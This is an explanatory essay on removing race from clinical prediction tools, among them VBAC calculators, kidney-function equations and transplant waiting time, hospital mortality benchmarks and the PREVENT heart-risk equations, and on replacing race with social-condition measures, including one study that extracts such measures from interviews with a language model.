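Another criticism is that the predictions could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy", as Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, a briefing from New York City's health department (VBAC stands for vaginal birth after caesarean). However, low scores can reduce the number of Black women who give birth vaginally without lowering the success rate, because the calculator's developers counted success only among women who tried labour. Suppose that 40 of every 100 Black women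 with an earlier caesarean try labour and 67% of them, or about 27, give birth vaginally. If low scores then discourage half of the 40, and the remaining 20 have the same chances as before, about 13 give birth vaginally. The success rate is still 67%, so developers who refitted the calculator would find the same race term. If doctors mainly turned away women with poor chances, the success rate would rise.

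But among all 100 women, vaginal births have fallen by half. A doctor who looks at the overall figures will see that few Black women give birth vaginally after a caesarean, as the calculator seemed to predict.

A low score could also reduce the success rate itself. A doctor who expects labour to fail may switch to surgery sooner, and the records will then show a failed labour. A second caesarean also leaves a woman without the vaginal birth that would have raised her score in her next pregnancy. Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, found that doctors at one health system blamed failed labour on the mother's condition more often for Black patients than for White ones. That category included uterine rupture, which is an emergency, but also exhaustion, which is partly a matter of judgement. Foley and colleagues did not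 know what scores the doctors had seen, so it remains a conjecture that low scores led to early surgery.

Bervell and colleagues also cite a review of 302 women who tried labour. Among the women who succeeded, 44.6% of Hispanic and 43.9% of Black women would have had an unfavourable score on a race-based calculator, compared with 9.5% and 12.1% on a race-neutral one. This comparison leaves out the women whose labour failed, so a calculator that gave everybody a favourable score would do best on it. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* (Cron, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) cites better evidence against the old calculator, from a study at an urban medical centre with a racially diverse population. The old calculator underestimated Black and Hispanic women's success rates there, and the 2021 version predicted more accurately.

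Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, compared national birth records from before and after the new calculator's release. They found no change in the rates of trying labour or of vaginal birth, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. The ratios of the later rates to the earlier ones ranged from 0.99 to 1.04, and every confidence interval included 1.

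Foley and colleagues found a different result in a single health system. Among 1,905 births, the odds that a woman tried labour were 63% higher after the new calculator appeared than before the COVID-19 pandemic. But the study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in those years could explain the rise. Over the whole period, 51.9% of Black patients and 33.8% of White patients tried labour, which is hard to reconcile with a calculator that kept large numbers of Black women from trying.

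The national result deserves more weight. It could mean that the race term had little effect on how many women tried labour, or that many doctors didn't change their practice when the formula changed. Cron and colleagues surveyed 125 obstetric clinicians in a New York hospital system in 2022. About 65% used a validated calculator, and 23% did not know that a version without race existed. Both explanations are consistent with the interviews, because a cut-off at a few hospitals can decide the care of individual women without changing national rates.

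Black women who try labour after a caesarean are also still less likely to give birth vaginally. Hikade and colleagues report a rate of 67.0%, compared with 77.2% for White women. The old calculator built a difference of this kind into each woman's prediction, so a hospital where Black women did worse would have got the results it expected. If the same hospital checks its results by race using the race-free version, it will see a shortfall for Black women, unless the calculator's other inputs account for the difference. Rubashkin and colleagues warn that some bias may remain because the new calculator treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, and they cite evidence that Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary ones.

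Coots and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care may also have shaped the American Heart Association's heart failure score. In the data used to develop it, Black patients died in hospital less often than others, which surprised its developers. Patients who have already seen a cardiologist are more likely to get a specialist bed, and Black patients are less likely to have seen one. The Black patients who reached specialist care may therefore have had unusually good care beforehand. If doctors then applied the score's low risk estimates to Black patients in general, fewer would get specialist beds, and the Black patients in the next data set would again be mainly those with good earlier care. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Coots and colleagues add that non-Black patients may really have been at higher risk. They advise against using the score in hospitals whose patients differ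 greatly from those in the original data, such as hospitals that mainly serve poor and uninsured people.

### The kidney multiplier and the transplant list

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine in a patient's blood to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests kidney disease, but muscular people also produce more of it. The first widely used equation, from 1999, included a race term. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that its developers justified the term on the grounds that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons".

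The developers of this race term explained it biologically from the start, not as a stand-in for poverty or unequal care. The equation raised a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 21%, and its successor raised it by 16%. In a version that also used cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, the increase was only 8%. This suggests that about half of the race term reflected differences in creatinine unrelated to the kidneys. Muscle may be one reason for those differences, but *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* notes that the assumption about muscle mass may not hold for every Black patient, particularly those who are frail or have chronic kidney disease. Patients who need a transplant often fit both descriptions.

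In the United States, a patient can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, or when dialysis begins. Suppose a Black patient's estimate would be 18 without the race term. A 16% increase raises it to 20.9, so the patient won't qualify by this measure until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. If that estimate fell by two units a year, it would take nearly a year and a half to drop from 20 to 17.2. Nothing on the laboratory report would look wrong in the meantime, and the patient's later place in the queue would seem to result from healthier kidneys.

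Obayemi and colleagues argue that the race term systematically overestimated Black patients' kidney function and made them wait too long. Coots and colleagues reply that the race-aware equations were largely accurate for Black and other patients, and that simply dropping the term makes Black patients look sicker than they are and could lead to overtreatment. They argue that policymakers who want Black patients to receive more kidneys should make that choice openly instead of building it into an estimate of kidney function. But even an equation that is right on average overestimates kidney function in a Black patient with little muscle, who therefore had to become sicker than others to qualify.

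The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, barred race-based estimates of kidney function for transplant listing in July 2022. In December 2022 its board voted to correct past waiting times, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a page from HRSA, the government agency that oversees the network. From 5 January 2023, hospitals had to search their waiting lists for Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged and backdate their waiting time.

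Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of the 274 Black candidates due for review at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, a mean of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Another 104 candidates regained no time because the hospital's records lacked an old laboratory result that would prove their case. Of the rest, nine had died and 26 had left the list before staff reached them, and 26 had already had a transplant. Other centres have reported that 26% and 54% of their candidates regained time. The correction also could not help people who never reached a waiting list.

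HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Under the national policy, 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, for a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The change among all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the policy reduced their transplants. Transplant rates then fell slowly and equally in both groups, which suggests that the policy did not cause the decline. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, transplants increased both for Black patients who joined the list before dialysis and for those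 who joined after starting it.

The recovered years measure the difference between two equations. Hospitals had no direct measurements of these patients' kidney function from years earlier, so the figures do not show how long each patient waited after their kidneys actually reached the threshold. They do show that one number in a formula determined when thousands of people could join a waiting list, and few of them would have known it.

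### Comparing hospitals

Regulators, insurers and hospitals also use prediction models to judge the quality of care. Hospitals with older and sicker patients will have more deaths, so evaluators use a model to estimate how many of a hospital's patients would die if its care were average. They then divide the observed number of deaths by this expected number. A ratio above 1 means that the hospital had more deaths than expected.

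Suppose that 8 of every 100 Black patients and 5 of every 100 White patients die after a certain operation nationwide, and that the two groups are equal in size and do not differ in age or recorded illness. A race-aware model predicts 8 deaths per 100 Black patients and 5 per 100 White patients, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.00 for both groups and does not show the disparity. A race-free model predicts 6.5 deaths per 100 patients in either group, so the same deaths give a ratio of 1.23 for Black patients and 0.77 for White patients.

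Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, warns that models trained on data from an unequal health system may treat its disparities as predictive features rather than correctable injustices. For example, a neural network trained on 4,046 patients to predict infections after spinal surgery treated being White as protective. Ahmed asks whether this reflected patients' biology or the quality of their care. If a hospital used that model as its benchmark, additional infections among its non-White patients would count as expected.

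The usual defence of adjusting for race is that an unadjusted comparison penalises hospitals for the patients they serve. For example, two hospitals might each have 100 patients, with patients of each race dying at exactly the national rate for that race.

| | Mostly Black patients (80 Black, 20 White) | Mostly White patients (20 Black, 80 White) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Expected, race-aware model | 7.4 | 5.6 |
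| Ratio, race-aware model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected, race-free model | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ratio, race-free model | 1.14 | 0.86 |

If Black patients die more often because they arrive poorer and with less earlier care, the first hospital's care is no worse than the second's. An insurer that cut its payments because of the 1.14 ratio would be taking money from the hospital whose patients need the most help. But if the gap arises because both hospitals treat their Black patients worse, the race-aware ratio of 1.00 makes the resulting deaths look expected at both. The death rates are the same in either case, so the ratios cannot show which explanation is correct.

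The adjustment can also disadvantage hospitals with many Black patients. Black patients on dialysis die at a lower rate, on average, than White patients, so a race-aware model predicts fewer deaths at centres that treat many of them, and ordinary results there can look poor. This fits the dialysis ratings described earlier, in which some of these centres scored better once researchers left race out.

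An overall ratio can conceal a gap even if the model is race-free. Suppose two hospitals each treat 200 Black and 200 White patients. At one, 16 Black and 10 White patients die. At the other, 13 of each die. Both hospitals have 26 deaths, 26 expected deaths and a ratio of 1.00, whichever model the evaluators choose. Reporting results separately by race shows the difference. It also lets evaluators compare each hospital's Black patients with Black patients elsewhere, so that a hospital does not look worse just because it treats more of them. Separate reporting works less well in small hospitals, where a difference between 16 and 10 deaths could easily be due to chance, and evaluators may have to combine several years of data.

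### A race-free algorithm that hid illness

The choice of outcome to predict can also conceal a disparity. Most lung cancer models estimate a smoker's chance of developing the disease, but at least one estimates the years of life gained from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy than White Americans, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and geography. Coots and colleagues describe a concern about label bias, in which a race-aware model of years gained may predict less benefit for a Black smoker than for a White smoker with the same chance of cancer. Black smokers could then be screened less because of their shorter life expectancy.

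Leaving race out does not always prevent this. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for care programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and social workers. The algorithm did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and used predicted cost as a proxy for need.

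Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm worked well as a predictor of cost. But the Black patients were sicker, and at the 97th percentile of scores, the threshold for the programme, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients cost less than White patients with the same needs because they receive less care.

Suppose insurers spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a White patient but only $1,600 on each one of a Black patient, who has more trouble seeing a doctor. If the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000, a White patient qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five.

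Neither a search for race terms nor a check of calibration against cost would have revealed the problem with this algorithm. Adding race would hardly have changed the predictions, since they already matched both groups' costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of patients' health. They estimated that an algorithm trained to predict a combination of health and cost would direct more help to Black patients.

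Coots and colleagues conclude that developers can sometimes prevent label bias by choosing the outcome carefully. For their example model of diabetes risk, they used a national survey that includes a blood test. They counted people as having diabetes if a doctor had diagnosed it or the test detected it, so the model could also learn from undiagnosed cases.

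## Replacing race with measures of social conditions

If a race term stands in for poverty, poor schooling and bad housing, the obvious remedy is to record those conditions and use them in the model instead. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in predicting heart disease, because the main American equations used to depend on race and their replacements can use a neighbourhood poverty score in its place.

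### Three ways to estimate heart risk

The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke, or dying of coronary heart disease, within ten years. There are four of them, for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Each has the same form:

**risk = 1 − S^exp(x − m)**

Here x is the sum of the patient's measurements, each multiplied by its weight, and m is the average of that sum in the patient's group. S is the share of people with an average sum who stay free of heart disease and stroke for ten years, and exp(x − m) is e raised to the power x − m. If S is 0.95 and a patient's sum is 0.7 above average, the risk is 9.8%. If S is 0.93, the same patient's risk is 13.6%. S, m and the weights all vary with race in the Pooled Cohort Equations, so race changes how much a high blood pressure reading or ten years of age adds to the sum, rather than only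 adding a fixed amount.

The calculator offers only two options for race, "African American" and "other". *Assessing cardiovascular disease risk and social determinants of health* calls this an oversimplification. It cites a review of 363 heart-risk tools, mostly from North America and Europe, in which only about 10% included race, so leaving race out is the usual practice in those regions.

The PREVENT equations have separate versions for men and women but not for different races. They add kidney function and statin use to the older list of risk factors, and they calculate kidney function with the race-free equation from 2021. A doctor can optionally enter the results of a blood test for long-term sugar levels and a urine test for protein, as well as the patient's ZIP code. The calculator converts the ZIP code into the Social Deprivation Index, which combines local figures on poverty, education,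 employment, home ownership, overcrowding, single-parent families and access to a car.

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* describes the equations as replacing race with this index. That is true only when the doctor enters a ZIP code, because the basic version contains no social information.

Britain's QRISK calculator uses deprivation and ethnicity as separate predictors, and neither replaces the other. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version, in 2007, included an area measure of deprivation, that QRISK2 added self-identified ethnicity in 2008, and that QRISK3 keeps both. QRISK's developers could include both because they had the records of ordinary National Health Service patients, which Horsfall and colleagues regard as broadly representative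 of the population. Horsfall and colleagues also report concerns that the results may not carry over from one general practice to another, since practices differ in how they code illnesses, how complete their records are and which patients they see.

### Adding social measures to the equations

A team led by Arnab Ghosh of Weill Cornell Medicine tested replacing race with social measures in a study that *JAMA Cardiology* published online in December 2023. They followed 11,638 people aged 45 to 79 for up to ten years, using data from REGARDS, a national study of Black and White Americans. They refitted the Pooled Cohort Equations to these data in three ways: separately by race, without race, and without race but with social measures added. The table gives each version's C-statistic, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, much like the area under the curve.

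| Group | Separate by race | Without race | Without race, with social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Black men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| White women | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| White men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Neither change made much difference. Every version was acceptably calibrated in all four groups, and adding social measures made the model slightly worse at sorting men into higher-risk categories.

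This result supports race-free equations but is weak evidence about social measures. In these data, race apparently added almost nothing to the predictions once the model included blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and smoking, so the social measures had no sizeable race term to replace. The calibration result is also less certain than it sounds, because the test can detect only errors that are large relative to the number of events in each group. MDedge, a medical news site, also notes that requiring consent may have skewed the sample and that the study may not have recorded every social influence on heart disease.

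Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, compared measures of people's own circumstances with measures of their neighbourhoods. They combined four American studies with 26,316 participants, 2,673 of whom had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease over a median of 13 years. After adjustment for age and sex, people with household incomes below $35,000 had a 35% higher rate of these events than people with higher incomes, and unemployed people had a 61% higher rate than others. People living in neighbourhoods where at least a quarter of residents were poor had a 28% higher rate.

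Xia and colleagues then added the social measures to each person's estimate from the Pooled Cohort Equations. Neighbourhood measures alone did not improve the ranking of patients, but neighbourhood and individual measures together raised the C-statistic by 0.005 among Black participants. Calibration also improved, by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the starting estimate already depended on race, this experiment does not show whether social measures can replace race.

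A social condition that raises risk by a third can add little to a prediction, partly because hardship does some of its damage through high blood pressure, diabetes and smoking, which the equations already include. The link between social conditions and heart disease weakened when Xia and colleagues adjusted for those factors. The C-statistic also depends mostly on strong predictors such as age. Adding income to a model that already ranks a 70-year-old smoker above a healthy 45-year-old does little to improve the ranking, even if income affects each person's risk.

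Zhang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, got a similar result with a different method. They first corrected the Pooled Cohort Equations to match average risk in their data, which covered 13,863 participants in two research studies and 307,931 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California. Most social measures did not improve the ranking of people by risk when added on their own. The exception was a neighbourhood deprivation index, which raised the C-statistic by 0.022 (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057) among Black men in the research studies. Adding many factors at once raised it by up to 0.07, but these included kidney disease, blood fats and a marker of inflammation, so social conditions can account for only part of the gain.

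These studies overlap, so they amount to fewer than three independent tests. All of Ghosh's participants came from REGARDS, as did 60% of Xia's and 79% of those in Zhang's research sample.

Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, followed a smaller group of 1,998 Baltimore adults aged 30 to 64, chosen to include more disadvantaged people. Of these, 56% were Black and 39% had incomes below 125% of the poverty line. PREVENT ranked their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease better than the Pooled Cohort Equations did (0.77 compared with 0.71). Among poverty, education, home ownership and employment, only unemployment still predicted cardiovascular death after accounting for the PREVENT estimate. People without work died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of people with jobs.

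Adding unemployment to PREVENT improved its predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Only 55 people died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Unemployment may also be a sign of illness in this study, since 378 of the 776 people without work said that disability or poor health was the reason.

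Social measures may improve predictions of heart disease less than predictions of some other outcomes. In the COVID-19 study described earlier, they noticeably improved predictions of hospital admission. Whether someone with an infection goes to hospital depends partly on having a doctor to call and someone at home to look after them, and weight, blood pressure and blood tests give little information about either.

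### How PREVENT performs for Black patients

The better test of a race-free model is whether it predicts accurately for each racial group in ordinary care. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied PREVENT to 2,500,291 American veterans, who had 407,342 heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure over a median follow-up of 5.8 years. They measured calibration as the slope of observed risk against predicted risk. A slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. If the slope is above 1, the model underestimates risk as risk rises, and if it is below 1, the model overestimates it.

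The slope for all veterans was 1.09, close to the ideal of 1. For heart attacks and strokes alone it was 1.15, while the Pooled Cohort Equations had a slope of 0.51 and so predicted roughly twice the risk that occurred. Sadiya Khan, a co-first author who also led the paper introducing PREVENT, said the test would reassure doctors that they could use PREVENT for vulnerable populations, according to Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025).

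Among Black veterans the slope was 1.29. If the line starts at zero, a Black veteran with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of about 12.9%. Mathew and colleagues describe the slopes as similar across racial and ethnic groups, with some variability. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) describes the same result as persistent underprediction, which recalibration only partly corrected. The second description is more useful to a doctor, since an error of that size would move many patients across a treatment threshold. The error is still much smaller than that of the Pooled Cohort Equations. The sample was also 94% male, so it provides little evidence about Black women.

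Other validations disagree with one another:

- *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 community patients. PREVENT's slopes were close to 1 in every racial and ethnic group, including separate Asian and Hispanic subgroups, while the older equations overestimated risk in all of them.
- The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a study of four large health systems, in which PREVENT predicted an average risk of 5% or 6%. Actual rates were higher at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt.
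- *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular* covered 6.4 million people and found generally good performance across world regions. Good average performance in a region can coexist with a large error for one group within it.

The clearest failure came among young adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) followed 161,202 Kaiser Permanente members who were in their thirties in 2008 and 2009. Over ten years, 1.4% of Black members developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% of members in the other groups. The equations predicted 54% of the observed risk for Black members and 96% to 107% for the other groups.

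Adding the Social Deprivation Index did not improve this. This may be because, in Gauen and colleagues' data, Black and Hispanic members were both more likely than White members to live in deprived neighbourhoods, but only Black members had a higher rate of disease. A score that raised the predictions for deprived neighbourhoods enough to fit Black members would have made them too high for Hispanic members. Similarly, Hispanic adults in the earlier mortality results lived longer than their social conditions would suggest.

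Gauen and colleagues excluded about three quarters of the young adults without earlier heart disease because they lacked a measurement that PREVENT needs or had a value outside its limits. Those who remained had seen a doctor recently enough to have blood tests, so they may have been less healthy than others their age. That difference would not explain why predictions were accurate for three groups and wrong for the fourth.

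Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 542,848 older and younger members of the same health system in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Adults*. Overall calibration was good, but it varied among Asian ethnic groups, whose rates of disease also differed widely. After adjustment for age and sex, 4.1 Filipino adults per 1,000 developed cardiovascular disease each year, compared with 2.6 Chinese adults. Among White members, the full version of PREVENT, with the neighbourhood score and both laboratory tests, had a C-statistic of 0.767, compared with 0.764 for the basic version.

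Researchers at Duke University's health system tested this approach more fully. According to Harris and colleagues, Hong and colleagues applied PREVENT to 406,230 patients and found that it substantially underpredicted risk for Black patients, people in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. Recalibrating the equations helped only modestly, and adding race, social conditions and the interactions between them made no material difference.

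The Duke result is a problem for both sides of the argument over race terms. If race were standing in for social conditions that the model lacked, adding either race or measures of those conditions should have improved the predictions. However, the comparison may concern how well the models ranked patients overall, since refitting a model with a race term would normally make its average prediction for each racial group match that group's average outcome. In that case, the result is the familiar finding that an added variable barely changes the C-statistic.

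### Deaths from other causes

Harris and colleagues suggest an explanation that has nothing to do with missing social data. Someone who dies of cancer at 60 cannot have a heart attack at 65, so a model has to allow for deaths from other causes. PREVENT does this, and the Pooled Cohort Equations did not. But PREVENT puts all other deaths into one category, whether they result from cancer, overdose, suicide or injury. The rate of other deaths is then a weighted sum:

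**λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃ + …**

Each λ on the right is the death rate from one cause, and each w is the weight of that cause among the people whose data the developers used. In that population, most non-cardiovascular deaths came from cancer. Among veterans and in poor communities, overdose, suicide and injury make up a larger share, and they relate to age, smoking and blood pressure differently than cancer does. Recalibration adjusts the overall level of predicted risk but does not change the weights. Harris and colleagues therefore expect predictions to be too low for Black patients, veterans and poor people, and too high for some Asian groups in which cancer dominates. Published validations roughly fit this pattern.

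They also think that some of the apparent error comes from how researchers measure outcomes. Many validations, including the one at Duke, use the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats people who die of other causes as if they could still have had a heart attack later. If 1% of a group have a heart attack each year and 2% die of something else, about 8.6% will have had a heart attack after ten years, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 9.5%. A model that predicted the true risk would seem to predict only 91% of the observed risk.

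This artefact is too small to account for a ratio of 0.54, and it cannot explain the gap among veterans, because Mathew and colleagues used a method that avoids it. The main hypothesis also has problems. Extra deaths from overdose or injury leave fewer people alive to have heart attacks, so a model that missed those deaths should overestimate heart risk. For the hypothesis to explain underprediction, the model would have to expect too many other deaths among Black patients, and nobody has shown that it does. Few people in their thirties die within ten years, so an error about those deaths could change their predicted heart risk by only a small fraction. Harris and colleagues accept that the effect may be very small in younger patients, yet the largest published error for Black patients is in that age group.

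Harris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs direct testing, and acknowledge that unmeasured causes of heart disease could explain the same pattern. As an easy first test, developers could split the other deaths into cancer and everything else, refit PREVENT, and see whether its predictions for Black patients improved.

### Statin eligibility

The switch to PREVENT changes who qualifies for treatment. Wright and colleagues calculated both scores for 50,123 patients who visited Vanderbilt's primary care clinics in 2023, and included the ZIP-code score for almost all of them. The average ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6% with PREVENT. It fell from 8.5% to 3.8% among Black patients and from 7.5% to 3.6% among White patients, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

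American guidelines have used a ten-year risk of 7.5% as the threshold for considering a statin. Of the 36,430 patients not already taking one, 9,541 met the threshold under the Pooled Cohort Equations and 2,079 under PREVENT, a drop of 78% overall and 81% among Black patients.

Because PREVENT gives lower risk estimates, some cardiologists want to lower the threshold, perhaps to 3%. The table compares eligibility under PREVENT with eligibility under the older equations at 7.5%.

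| Patients | PREVENT, 7.5% threshold | PREVENT, 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | −78.2% | +27.5% |
| Black | −81.2% | −4.7% |
| White | not given separately | +32.7% |

A lower threshold would therefore more than make up the loss for White patients, while slightly fewer Black patients would qualify than before. The older equations gave Black patients higher scores than White patients with the same measurements, so removing race reduced Black patients' eligibility more. Whether they are worse off depends on their true risk. If the old scores were far too high, as the studies of veterans and Kaiser members found, many of the patients who lost eligibility had little need of a statin. If PREVENT also underestimates risk for Black patients in particular, some of them will miss a drug that would help. PREVENT underestimated risk overall in some health systems, including Vanderbilt.

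The neighbourhood score slightly reduced the disproportionate loss, as intended, because it lowered estimated risk only in patients who were not Black. Black patients still had the largest relative fall in estimated risk. Wright and colleagues add that Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely to take them. They ask whether putting race back would improve accuracy, which they call controversial.

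Harris and colleagues note that the 2025 American blood pressure guideline already uses PREVENT's estimates to determine who should be treated for high blood pressure.

### What a neighbourhood score misses about a person

An area score gives everyone in an area the same number, whatever their circumstances. Xia and colleagues measured how well people's own circumstances matched those of their neighbourhoods using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.18 for education, 0.21 for income and 0.01 for unemployment, so a neighbourhood's unemployment rate was almost no help in predicting whether a resident had a job.

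Xia and colleagues' figures for income imply a squared correlation of about 0.05 between having a low income and living in a poor neighbourhood. By the measurement-error formula, if the errors in the neighbourhood measure were random, adding the measure to a model would remove only about a twentieth of low income's contribution to the race term.

The errors differ by race, as Ohio's birth records for 2012 to 2021 show. They cover almost 1.3 million children, with each mother's schooling and a deprivation index for the census tract where she lived. Among children whose mothers had at least 12 years of schooling, 60% of Black children lived in a tract with a high deprivation score, compared with 19% of White children. Among children whose mothers had less than 12 years, the index missed 46% of White children and 19% of Black children, because they lived in tracts without a high score. At the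 median, Black children whose mothers had studied beyond high school lived in tracts as deprived as those of White children whose mothers had not finished high school.

A model that uses a neighbourhood-based score will overstate hardship for many better-off Black families and overlook many poor White ones. Critics object to race terms for the same two errors, which are milder here. The score differs between racial groups partly because American neighbourhoods are segregated, so using a patient's address brings some of the effect of race back into the model.

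Neighbourhoods can also affect health directly. In Xia and colleagues' data, people in areas with low education levels had more heart disease even after adjustment for their own education, income and employment. Possible reasons include air quality, food shops and distance to a clinic. An area score may therefore describe a neighbourhood fairly well even if it is a poor measure of a resident's income, so a model would need both individual and area measures. Studies of heart risk usually define neighbourhoods by census tract, which typically has about 4,000 residents. PREVENT uses ZIP codes, most of which are larger and more mixed, so the published tests may overstate how well its score works.

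Measures of social conditions can also miss a patient's past. PREVENT uses the patient's current ZIP code, so a woman who moves at 55 from the poor district where she grew up to a wealthier suburb immediately gets a lower risk estimate, though her arteries have not changed. Measures of individuals can have the same fault, as the single interviews in the mortality studies did. The employment question in the Baltimore study covered only the previous month, so it put a man who had lost his job three weeks earlier, after thirty years of steady work, in the same category as one who had rarely found work.

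### Gaps in medical records

Developers choose area scores largely because addresses are easy to get. Wright and colleagues could calculate the Social Deprivation Index for 99.6% of their patients. Information about individual patients' social conditions is much scarcer. American hospitals have diagnosis codes for problems such as homelessness and lack of food, but only 1.9% of admissions include one, according to a study cited in Ronaghi, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Structured Insight from Unstructured Data*. The Kaiser Permanente data that Zhang and colleagues used covered more than 300,000 people but did not include education, income, employment or marital status, so the researchers had only neighbourhood measures of these factors.

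Studies that ask people directly about their social conditions also have missing data. Xia and colleagues excluded 8,453 people because some social information was missing, more than they excluded for any other reason. When they included these people, those with no recorded income or employment status had a higher risk of heart disease than those who had answered. A model that assumed people with missing answers were average would underestimate their risk.

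Some clinics now routinely ask patients about their social conditions. OCHIN, an American non-profit that supplies electronic records to community clinics, had recorded more than 456,000 social screenings, according to *AI Tool Seeks to More Accurately Predict Heart Disease Risk* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026). OCHIN and the UMass Chan Medical School are working on an AI tool that adds social information to heart-risk prediction. A representative said clinics could also use the answers directly, for instance by connecting a patient who has lost their housing with local services. Clinics can help patients this way even if the information does not improve a risk score, whereas a race term does not identify a need they can address.

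### Extracting social conditions with language models

Patients often mention money, family or housing to their doctors, who sometimes write this down. Language models could turn such text into data that a prediction model can use. Ronaghi and colleagues tried this with interviews instead of doctors' notes. They asked 65 people with type 2 diabetes from a Stanford clinic, all aged 65 or older, to talk freely about their lives and illness. Most interviews were under 1,500 words.

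GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first identified the main themes. A search program then found the relevant passages in each interview, and the model rated the patient from 1 to 5 on fifteen subjects, such as financial stress, housing, family support and barriers to care. It had to explain each rating and quote the interview, so that readers could check it. The researchers checked five interviews themselves. About 17% of the ratings were missing because the subject had not come up, and the researchers filled these in from patients with similar answers.

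They then used the ratings to predict each patient's HbA1c, the blood test for long-term sugar levels. They tried four kinds of model, each with the social ratings, with laboratory results and with both, making twelve combinations. Only two of the twelve predicted HbA1c in new patients better than using the average for everyone, and the better of the two explained less than 5% of the variation. But the laboratory results alone, which included blood glucose, also did worse than the average. Since glucose is closely related to HbA1c, the sample was evidently too small to show whether any input was useful.

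Ronaghi and colleagues also asked several language models to read each interview, with the HbA1c values removed, and judge whether the patient's level was low, medium or high. The models were right 60% of the time. Two thirds of the patients were in the medium group, so always answering "medium" would have been right 66% of the time.

The study shows that a language model can produce plausible, checkable ratings from a conversation. It does not show that the ratings improve prediction, and a newer model would not have fixed the small sample. Larger studies would also have to account for what people choose to write down. If doctors ask about rent and food mainly when a patient looks poor, their notes will describe hardship well for some patients and hardly at all for others, and a language model cannot recover the missing information.

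## What predictions lose when race is left out

Developers who remove a race term often have no good measure of social conditions to replace it. The model then underestimates risk for any group that falls ill more often than others with the same measurements. People who want to keep race in prediction models consider this error a harm in itself. It mainly affects minority patients, because a single formula for everyone fits the largest group best.

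### Diabetes and colorectal cancer

Ladin and colleagues illustrate the harm of leaving race out with the records of 1.1 million Americans who had prediabetes, a blood sugar level above normal but below the range for diabetes. Black patients' risk of diabetes was about 35% higher than White patients', and a model with ten variables and no race term systematically underestimated it. Adding race brought the model's predictions into line with actual outcomes. If a health system used the race-free model to offer a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, roughly those above 10%, some White patients would get places ahead of Black patients whose risk is higher.

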